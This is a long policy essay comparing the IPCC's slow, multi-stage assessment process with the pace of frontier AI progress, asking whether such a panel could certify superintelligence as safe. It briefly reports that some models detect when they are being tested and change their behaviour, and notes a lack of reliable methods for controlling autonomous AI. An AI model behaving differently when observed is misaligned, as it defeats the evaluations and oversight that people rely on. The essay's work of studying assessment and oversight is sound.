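# IPCC assessment cycles and the pace of frontier AI: could a multi-year review certify that superintelligence is safe?

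## The safety-consensus condition and how an IPCC report is made

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for doing so and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, what procedure they would follow or how long they would have.

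The petition's preamble describes its aim as creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a moratorium in the usual sense. A public petition can leave open who decides whether there is a scientific consensus on safety, but a government that wrote this condition into law would have to appoint somebody to decide. The best-known model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments. Its last full assessment took more than seven years, while the abilities of AI systems change within months. Whether a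 panel for AI would have to be that slow depends on how the IPCC spent those years.

Superintelligence has no agreed threshold. Hardin's press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The preamble to the Statement is stricter and requires AI to outperform all humans by a significant margin at "essentially all cognitive tasks". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so it refers to different systems after every major release. Certification means a formal finding that the scientific condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence holds.

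### Assessing and certifying

The IPCC does not certify anything. *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 1998) defines its role as assessing the scientific, technical and socio-economic information on human-induced climate change, in reports that are neutral with respect to policy. The IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. It works from the peer-reviewed and internationally available literature, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. Its reports use a calibrated vocabulary to show how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. A report can validly conclude that experts disagree. Governments read the reports and decide what to do.

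Certification would therefore be a new use of the method, and it would require at least one addition, a pass mark, which the IPCC has never had to set. Someone would have to decide in advance which experts count and how confident they must be for a consensus to be "broad". The panel would then have to answer yes or no.

"Consensus" also has two meanings here. IPCC authors report on agreement among scientists, while the governments that endorse the report must, under the *Principles*, use their best endeavours to agree on its wording. If they fail, dissenting governments can have their views explained and recorded, so the rules do not give any one country a veto over a report. The Statement calls for agreement among scientists, which an IPCC-style panel would deliver only through a text that governments had also negotiated.

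### The steps of a report

In each assessment cycle, the IPCC plans, writes and approves one full set of reports. Three working groups (on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation) produce one report each, and a synthesis report draws these together. The sixth cycle and its reports are called AR6, and the seventh AR7. Within a cycle the IPCC also produces shorter special reports on single subjects. All of these reports go through much the same steps.

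Every report begins with a scoping meeting. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the scientists whom governments elect to lead the cycle) nominate experts, some of whom are selected to draft an outline. The Panel (the member governments in plenary session) then decides whether the report should go ahead and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments therefore decide which questions the report will address before the assessment begins. This would be the stage for an AI panel to define "safely and controllably".

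Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau of the relevant working group picks from the lists, though it may add people it knows from their publications. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, the author team should reflect the range of scientific views, include people from developing countries, balance the sexes and mix newcomers with veterans. The Working Group I report of AR6, on physical science, had 234 authors, all volunteers.

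The authors write a first draft, which goes to outside experts. The revised draft goes to both experts and governments, along with a first version of the summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. After another revision, governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with the comments, and the IPCC (2024) promises a written response to reviewers' comments in a fact sheet on the process. According to the IPCC (2021), 750 experts made 23,462 comments on the first draft of the Working Group I report, and governments and 1,279 experts made 51,387 on the second. That comes to about 320 comments for each author, not counting the more than 3,000 that 47 governments made on the final summary.

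Authors can use a journal study only if it meets two deadlines. Researchers must submit it to a journal by a date shortly before the report's second draft, and the journal must accept it by the evidence cut-off, shortly before the final draft. For Working Group I, these dates were 31 December 2019 and 31 January 2021, so a study completed in spring 2020 was too late for the report published in August 2021. Authors may also use material from outside journals, such as government and industry reports, if they check its quality themselves.

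In the last step, government delegates meet in plenary and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on each sentence. Authors attend to make sure that no change contradicts the underlying chapters, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on endorsement. Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, without debating the text, to signify that they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced. Line-by-line approval is demanding even for a short summary. The IPCC's (2018) pre-pandemic schedule for Working Group I allowed five days for the session, but delegates had to meet online, and the session ran from 26 July to 6 August 2021.

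### The same steps at two speeds

The Working Group I report and the special report on global warming of 1.5°C, both from the sixth cycle, went through this sequence at very different speeds. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments invited the IPCC to write the special report, as the IPCC recalled when it sent them the final draft. The Working Group I dates below come from the 2018 schedule and, for the later steps, from the IPCC's *Changes to the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Strategic Planning Schedule* (2022), which lists postponements. The special report's dates come from the IPCC's *SR1.5 Schedule* (2017) and *Progress Report of the Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018).

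| Step | AR6 Working Group I | Special report on 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to produce the report | February 2015 | April 2016 |
| First meeting of lead authors | 25–29 June 2018 | 6–10 March 2017 |
| Expert review of first draft | 29 April–23 June 2019 | 31 July–24 September 2017 |
| Last date for submitting studies to journals | 31 December 2019 | 1 November 2017 |
| Expert and government review of second draft | 2 March–5 June 2020 | 8 January–25 February 2018 |
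| Evidence cut-off | 31 January 2021 | 15 May 2018 |
| Final government review | 3 May–20 June 2021 | 4 June–24 July 2018 |
| Publication | August 2021 | October 2018 |

The 1.5°C special report took 19 months from the first author meeting to publication, and the Working Group I report took 38. People often say a special report takes about two years, which is a fair round figure, but the length depends on the starting point. Counted from the governments' decision, the 1.5°C report took 30 months.

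The special report went through every stage. Its authors held four meetings, as the Working Group I authors did, and took two full drafts through outside review. They received 12,895 comments from 489 reviewers on the first draft. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, counted nearly 25,600 comments on the second. All three working groups had to approve the summary jointly, a first for a special report. According to IISD, delegates moved some passages from the plenary to smaller groups. The main difference was that the authors had less time between stages. They also had a narrower subject, and special reports in that cycle ran to 600–900 pages, compared with 2,000–3,000 for working group reports.

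Some of the review periods were slightly shorter too. The 2011 procedures set eight weeks as the normal length of an expert review, with a minimum of six, and require at least eight weeks for any review that involves governments. The second review of the 1.5°C report lasted seven weeks. The rules allowed this because the Panel can make exceptions to all these periods.

### Why the cycles grew longer

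Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the timing of IPCC reports lists when each cycle formally began, when governments agreed its timetable and when the reports appeared. The lengths in the last column are calculated from those dates.

| Cycle | Formal start | Timetable agreed | Synthesis report | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | June 1989 | August 1990 | 21 |
| Second | February 1992 | June 1993 | December 1995 | 46 |
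| Third | September 1997 | October 1998 | September 2001 | 48 |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2003 | November 2007 | 67 |
| Fifth | April 2008 | October 2009 | November 2014 | 79 |
| Sixth | October 2015 | September 2017 | March 2023 | 89 |

Measuring cycles from their formal start dates slightly exaggerates the slowdown, because the early cycles had long gaps between them. The second synthesis report came 64 months after the first, and the sixth came 100 months after the fifth. That is still a large increase, even though the basic steps of the IPCC's method can fit into much less time.

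The pandemic delayed the sixth cycle. Working Group I had planned its approval session for April 2021 and held it fifteen weeks late. The final government review of the synthesis report began in November 2022, nine months late. Even if the pandemic caused all nine months of that delay, the sixth cycle would have lasted 80 months without it, almost exactly as long as the fifth. Cycles had already grown from 21 months to 79 by 2014, so that growth must have other causes.

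One is that the IPCC took on more reports. In the sixth cycle (AR6), it produced three special reports and a methodology report (guidance for national greenhouse gas inventories) on top of the three working group reports and the synthesis. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an article on a January 2024 meeting in Istanbul, quotes a planning paper that attributes the heavy workload of AR6 to an "unprecedented number of reports", a fast-growing literature and significantly more review comments on the final government drafts.

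The literature has grown faster than the IPCC's ability to cover it. Working Group I alone cited more than 14,000 papers. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the number of studies cited in IPCC reports fell from 60% of the number of climate studies in a major index in the first assessment to about 15% in the sixth. Al Khourdajie allows that IPCC authors may have become choosier. Still, a cycle four times as long as the first did not produce fuller coverage, so a panel for AI could not count on catching up with its literature by taking more time.

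Governments account for part of the rest, through their comments on drafts and the time they take to agree a timetable. That took them less than seven months in the first cycle and almost two years in the sixth. The sixth cycle lasted 89 months, and Working Group I's lead authors did not meet until 32 months into it. They then took 38 months to write their report and see it through review and approval, and the synthesis report appeared 19 months later. During the first 32 months the IPCC was scoping several reports and writing the 1.5°C one, but more than half of the cycle still fell outside the period in which the physical scientists were doing their assessment.

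Formal review takes up a small part of the time needed to produce an IPCC report. At the lengths set in the procedures, the three rounds total about 24 weeks. In Working Group I they lasted about 29 weeks, including a pandemic extension, out of more than three years. Most of the remaining time went to writing, answering comments, meeting and waiting for papers to appear in journals. Some of that work is hard to speed up because 234 volunteers with other jobs cannot answer 75,000 comments in two weeks. Full-time authors working on a smaller report could do it faster.

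A full IPCC assessment is still slow. The planning paper for the Istanbul meeting put the time for a single working group report at four years and for a special report at three to three and a half, which is longer than the 1.5°C report took. It put the minimum for a complete set of reports with a synthesis at about four and a half years. A certifying panel that covered a whole field in three large volumes, as the IPCC does, would probably need at least that long. The difference between four and a half years and seven, though, comes from what governments ask for and how they schedule it.

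In Istanbul, the member countries could have replaced the full assessment with a series of about four special reports. Nearly all of them wanted the usual set of working group reports, and the Panel kept it, with a single special report alongside. According to the planning paper, a series of special reports would also have greatly limited how comprehensively authors could assess the literature. The IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report* page lists the next synthesis report for late 2029, more than six years after the cycle began in July 2023, although governments have been arguing ever since over when the working group reports should come out.

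For certification, the 1.5°C report is the closer precedent. The IPCC writes special reports when governments want a specific issue assessed, and whether anyone can build superintelligence safely is one issue, however hard. Thirty months from decision to publication is therefore a better first estimate than 89 for an IPCC-style panel working under the IPCC's present rules. Even 30 months may be optimistic, because the 1.5°C report could draw on five earlier assessments and an established procedure, and the first panel to assess superintelligence would have neither.

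## The case that a multi-year cycle would certify obsolete systems

Some people, including several who write AI assessments for governments, think even 30 months would be far too long, because a panel would spend that time studying systems that developers had already replaced. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI backed by 30 countries, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are lead writers of its second edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they issued an update before the first edition was a year old because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report" to capture.

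When the first edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were new and their implications uncertain. By the time of the update, developers were training all major general-purpose models to reason this way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best systems rose from about 5% to about 25% correct within the year. Most of the gains did not need larger training runs, so a panel that had agreed at its scoping meeting to judge progress by the size of training runs would have missed them.

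The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions, but research lags so far behind AI development that the chance to decide may have passed when the evidence arrives. Dickinson's *AI explained*, an article for UN News, instead says that the technology may already have moved on by the time enough evidence exists. Governments may then decide in time but on evidence about older technology, and this would be the main concern for a certifying panel.

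The panel could assess only systems that researchers had already tested and written about, while developers would want the certificate in order to build something more capable. The panel would therefore have to either leave out the systems developers wanted certified or certify systems it had never examined. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so any certificate would have to extrapolate from existing systems, and the older those systems were, the further the panel would have to extrapolate.

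Tests also go out of date. The United Nations panel notes that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which can no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. A report's outline could easily commit its authors to tests that stop being informative before governments approve the text.

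### Time horizons and doubling times

Much of the argument about speed relies on the 50% time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The procedure appears on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates as it tests new models. METR uses software tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. From the results, METR fits a curve that predicts the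 agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

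The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. If it is six months, a one-hour horizon becomes four hours after a year. The United Nations panel cites a study that found a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 during a two-year special report.

METR's own estimates depend on the starting year and the set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161), and 89 days for models since 2024. On METR's previous set of tasks, the figure for models since 2023 was 165 days.

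Outside analysts have mostly confirmed the rate. One reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

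The estimates below show that uncertainty has grown with the horizons. The first four come from METR's January release, the fifth from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | METR first posted an estimate | 50% time horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
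| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 |

The January figures for recent models are probably a little high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake, and correcting it in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The bigger problem is that METR has too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. In January it had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By spring 2026, METR could tell that the best models had improved greatly, but it could not tell whether one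 of them had a horizon of six hours or 60 hours.

METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

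Progress may also be speeding up. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A panel that worked from published literature, as the IPCC does, would learn less than METR did, and later.

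### A report begun in December 2024

Suppose governments had begun a special report in December 2024 on whether anyone could build superintelligence safely, then approved and published it in December 2026. If its later stages were spaced like those of the IPCC's 1.5°C report, the lead authors would have first met in May 2025, and experts would have reviewed the first draft in October and November 2025. Researchers would have had until 1 January 2026 to submit studies to journals, and the evidence cut-off would have been in mid-July 2026.

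At the scoping stage, governments would have known that the best models answered about 75% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. In January 2025 the longest time horizon was about 40 minutes, according to the study that Bengio and colleagues cite. By the first author meeting, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) had described a test of abstract reasoning on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. An outline written then would reasonably have treated abstract reasoning as a serious weakness.

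The first draft would have gone out for review just as Mazeika and colleagues (2025) published the *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Few reviewers would have objected if the draft had said that AI could do almost no freelance work to a professional standard.

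Much had changed by the July 2026 cut-off. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had built for testing. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The authors could have used these results, but only from sources outside journals, because no study that met the January deadline could have tested the model.

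The largest changes came after the cut-off. On 9 November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this result from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, only eight months had passed since the first success against the small network.

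Under the IPCC's rules, the report could not have included any of these results. Delegates at the approval session would have read about them in the news, but the report's authors would have had to keep the summary consistent with chapters finished months earlier. Governments would therefore have approved statements about AI capabilities that they knew were wrong.

In hindsight, it is easy to choose tests on which scores rose sharply. The score on GPQA Diamond was already 75% in December 2024, so it had much less room to rise. The report could also have described trends, which would have kept it useful for longer. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Within two months she thought this was much too conservative. But if "about a work week" means 40 hours, the latest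 figure is near her 80th percentile. Her forecast was too low, but it was a far better guide to the end of 2026 than the five-hour horizon of the best model METR had measured when she made it.

### How much benchmark gains change in practice

A report's failure to include a rise in test scores would matter less if the rise had changed little outside the tests. METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a computer can score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It also does not try to measure a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks. A panel that had to certify safety would care more about 99% reliability than about a 50% success rate.

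Other results from November 2026 show the same weakness in the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's latest tests included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

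In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the charts also mislead about the rate of progress. He compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with time horizons that others extrapolated from METR's chart using Epoch's index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

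Naam's criticism applies to extrapolated horizons more than to the ones METR measured. Some of the gap may also come from METR's model, which doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. This makes its 80% horizons too long by an order of magnitude, according to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. But correcting the flaw would shift the horizons down without changing their growth rate much, so the flaw would not explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew so slowly. If practical ability really grows more slowly than test scores, a two-year-old report would be less out of date than the scores suggest.

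These gains are also hard to measure. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The rise from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 shows that models now solve almost all of its puzzles, but not how much more capable they have become in general.

These objections apply less to the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, and less still to hacking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct results). Success at breaking into a network is also easy to check, since the attempt either works or fails. Practical gains may therefore be fastest in one of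 the areas where a safety panel would most need current evidence. But the Statement defines superintelligence as outperforming humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so weak judgment is a reason to think it is further away than the coding results suggest.

### Whether findings about safety expire as quickly

METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, so a doubling time of four months doesn't directly show how long findings on safety last. None of METR's figures implies that a study of how to monitor an AI system, for example, loses half its value every four months. To show that a multi-year cycle would certify obsolete systems, someone would also have to show that the findings behind the certificate depended on what those systems could do.

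Some findings clearly become obsolete when a new model arrives. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. A certificate that relied on that failure would have been worthless once GPT-6 Astra arrived. More capable models can also undermine the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence about a model's successors, even if their scores are identical.

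Other findings could outlast several generations of models. In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. That finding would stand until someone developed a better method of control, even if models became more capable. The panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to harder tests in realistic environments, research on what happens inside models, and monitoring after release.

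The speed of AI progress is therefore a much bigger problem for a panel that concludes superintelligence is safe than for one that concludes it is not. A finding of safety has to hold for systems more capable than any the panel has studied, and each new generation of systems is another test of it. A finding that superintelligence is unsafe can stay correct for years if nobody solves the underlying problem, and if somebody does, a slow panel would mainly be late to recognize the solution.

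## The case that slow procedure gives an assessment its authority

Making the panel faster, the obvious remedy for evidence that dates so quickly, could weaken its assessments if it meant cutting corners. Jim Skea, the British energy researcher who has chaired the IPCC since July 2023, thinks they would lose much of their value. In *'We are not in crisis'* (2025), the news agency AFP asked him whether an organisation that takes five to seven years over its reports was still relevant. Skea replied that the IPCC's elaborate review takes time, but that its reports then carry the authority of the scientists and the consensus of governments. If the IPCC compromised its procedures, he said, "we would lose that authority".

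For AI, the argument would be that governments could easily ignore a quick finding about superintelligence. Being ignored would do more harm to a safety certificate than to a climate report, because a government can cut emissions without accepting everything the IPCC has written. But a ban that ends when a panel finds superintelligence safe will hold only if the countries able to build it accept the panel's answer, even when the answer is no.

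Skea's example of the IPCC's influence was the special report on 1.5°C, which he said had a huge impact on climate negotiations. Its influence is some evidence that the procedure gives a report authority. But the report went through every stage in 19 months, so it does not show that the procedure has to take seven years.

### What the slow steps are for

Outside review is meant to catch mistakes, but it misses some. The IPCC's 2007 assessment contained an error about how fast Himalayan glaciers were receding. Still, several rounds of comments let reviewers check what the authors changed after the previous round. Jonathan Lynn, then the IPCC's head of communications, defended this repetition in a 2017 Inside Climate News article, *Has the UN Climate Assessment Process Become Obsolete?* He said it was not clear how to fit repeated drafting, comment and review into smaller or continuous assessments.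 A year later, the 1.5°C report showed that it was possible, at least in a smaller assessment.

More time is also supposed to let poorer countries take part. At the IPCC's October 2025 session in Lima, Saudi Arabia said that many developing countries cannot quickly find experts, run a national review and send in comments (Bomzan, 2025, *Clash over IPCC's AR7 timeline*). Their researchers also wait longer to publish and have less access to journals, so an early evidence cut-off excludes more of their work than of other researchers' work. Carbon Brief noted that Patricia Nying'uro, who coordinates Kenya's dealings with the IPCC, has made the same point about the current schedule.

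Finally, governments that have approved a summary line by line will find it awkward to dispute its findings later. Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that this helped in the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement. When countries challenged the science at the workshops, IPCC authors pushed back, defending summaries that those governments had already approved. In Hare's view, the authors were able to establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal.

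Governments object more readily to text they have not approved. At the Bangkok session in March 2026, the scientists leading Working Group I presented a progress report with an annex on an IPCC co-sponsored workshop about climate tipping points. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Saudi Arabia and India demanded that the annex be removed because the Panel had never approved the topic, and Saudi Arabia argued that such a text would need line-by-line approval. The IPCC's legal officer said that progress reports do not imply the Panel's endorsement. Saudi Arabia still would not take note of the report, and the meeting moved on. A government that disliked a finding about superintelligence could raise the same objection if only scientists had approved it.

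Approval has limits too. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that new IPCC reports would put countries under much more pressure to be ambitious in the next stocktake, but would not change their basic interests. Governments also rely on material that has not been approved line by line. Kari de Pryck, who lectures at the University of Geneva, noted that governments' submissions to the first stocktake cited the UN Environment Programme's annual reports, updates from the International Energy Agency and analysis by the charity Oxfam. Quick reports can clearly be influential without governments' approval, but each government can choose which of them to cite.

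### Complaints from climate scientists

Some climate scientists have long thought that the IPCC gives up too much speed for authority. In 2013, as the first part of the fifth assessment was about to appear, Scientific American's *The IPCC Has to Move Faster to Remain Relevant* called the assessment "already out-of-date". It cited a study from the previous November that found Arctic permafrost thawing much faster than expected, and new modelling in which tropical storms became more numerous as well as stronger. Neither result was in the report. The editors argued that such omissions led the IPCC to underestimate the risks of climate change, and that long gaps between reports gave reluctant governments an excuse to wait for the next one. They wanted short reports on single topics, drafts that anyone could comment on online, and permanent staff instead of volunteers.

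The same complaints appeared in the Inside Climate News article when governments met in Montréal to plan the sixth assessment. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist, called the process "obsolete, outdated, and a waste of experts' valuable time". She said research on ice sheets, natural climate variability and the causes of extreme weather had changed massively since the cut-off for the fifth assessment, and no new assessment would cover it until 2022. Andrew Weaver, who had contributed to several IPCC assessments before becoming a politician in British Columbia, thought the promise of a more certain report in a few years gave politicians "a way out".

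Skea, who then co-chaired the working group on mitigation, conceded that the IPCC could be conservative and slow to change its products. He also said that in 2015 it had considered dropping the sixth assessment and writing more special reports instead. Many countries objected, particularly developing ones, which have less capacity to produce comprehensive reports of their own. Governments eventually ordered both a full assessment and three special reports. Thomas Stocker, a co-chair in the previous cycle, called this a huge burden on the scientists.

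These replies explain why governments accept evidence that is already old when a report comes out. Governments can rely on older evidence in climate science because new research has mostly refined the main findings or made them more worrying. All of *Scientific American*'s examples showed greater danger than the report had described. A government that relied on the 2013 report would have underestimated the danger but would not have concluded that the climate was safe. New evidence about AI can reverse a finding of safety, so Skea's defence of slow procedure is weaker for a panel that might certify superintelligence as safe.

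### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The current cycle is the best evidence of how much the need for consensus can delay the IPCC's work. Governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the AR7 synthesis report in 2029, but they could not agree on dates for the three working group reports that must precede it. They failed at six sessions in a row: Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026. By December 2026 the cycle had gone 41 months without a settled timetable, while no earlier cycle had needed more than 23 months to settle one.

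Countries disagree about whether all three reports should come out before the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries among those that want the reports by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal in asking for more time, and China, South Africa and Algeria are among the countries that have backed them.

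Supporters of the 2028 dates say late reports would be much less useful. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary, *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025), records Vanuatu's warning in Lima that delay would deprive countries of crucial information before key international meetings. Australia added that countries with little climate science of their own need IPCC reports to take part in such meetings. Supporters also deny the schedule is rushed. Climate Analytics (2025) calculated that the whole cycle would last about six and a half years, close to the length of the previous two. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the cycle would include fewer special reports than AR6.

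A Working Group I report in May 2028 would give its authors 29 months from their first meeting in December 2025, compared with about 34 in AR6, excluding the pandemic delay. Saudi Arabia still accepts that date. Its objection, like India's, concerns the reports on impacts and mitigation, which governments would have to review and approve soon afterwards.

Kenya's delegate in Lima described a realistic timeline as "a great equalizer", because back-to-back reviews are hardest on countries with few officials to handle them. India proposed that reviews last eight weeks and that none take place in June, October, November or December, when UN climate negotiations keep the same officials busy. Its allies added that no two working groups should have drafts under review at the same time. Taken literally, these rules would leave room for only three reviews a year, two between January and May and one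 between July and September. The three reports need nine reviews between them, so the reviews alone would take almost three years.

Skea said he struggled to see the problem with overlapping reviews, since experts, not governments, review the first drafts. The co-chairs had scheduled the first reviews of the impacts and mitigation reports to overlap so that experts could read both drafts together. Sweden argued that a longer timeline would itself put pressure on authors by giving them more literature to assess. Joy Pereira, a co-chair of the mitigation group, said that authors with too little time could not do a comprehensive assessment, but that a long timeline might cause them to drift away.

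India has a stronger case when it says that no IPCC rule requires reports in time for a stocktake. In 2017 the IPCC considered three ways of matching its cycles to the stocktakes: shortening the cycles to five years, lengthening them to ten with an update halfway, or keeping them at seven and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The group studying these options deadlocked, so governments never settled the question.

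By the end of the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, delegates had narrowed seven possible timetables to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
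| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under options 1 and 4, all three reports would come out before the stocktake ends. Under option 3, which Russia called ideal, the final report would appear only ten months later than under option 1, but governments have argued about the dates for almost three years.

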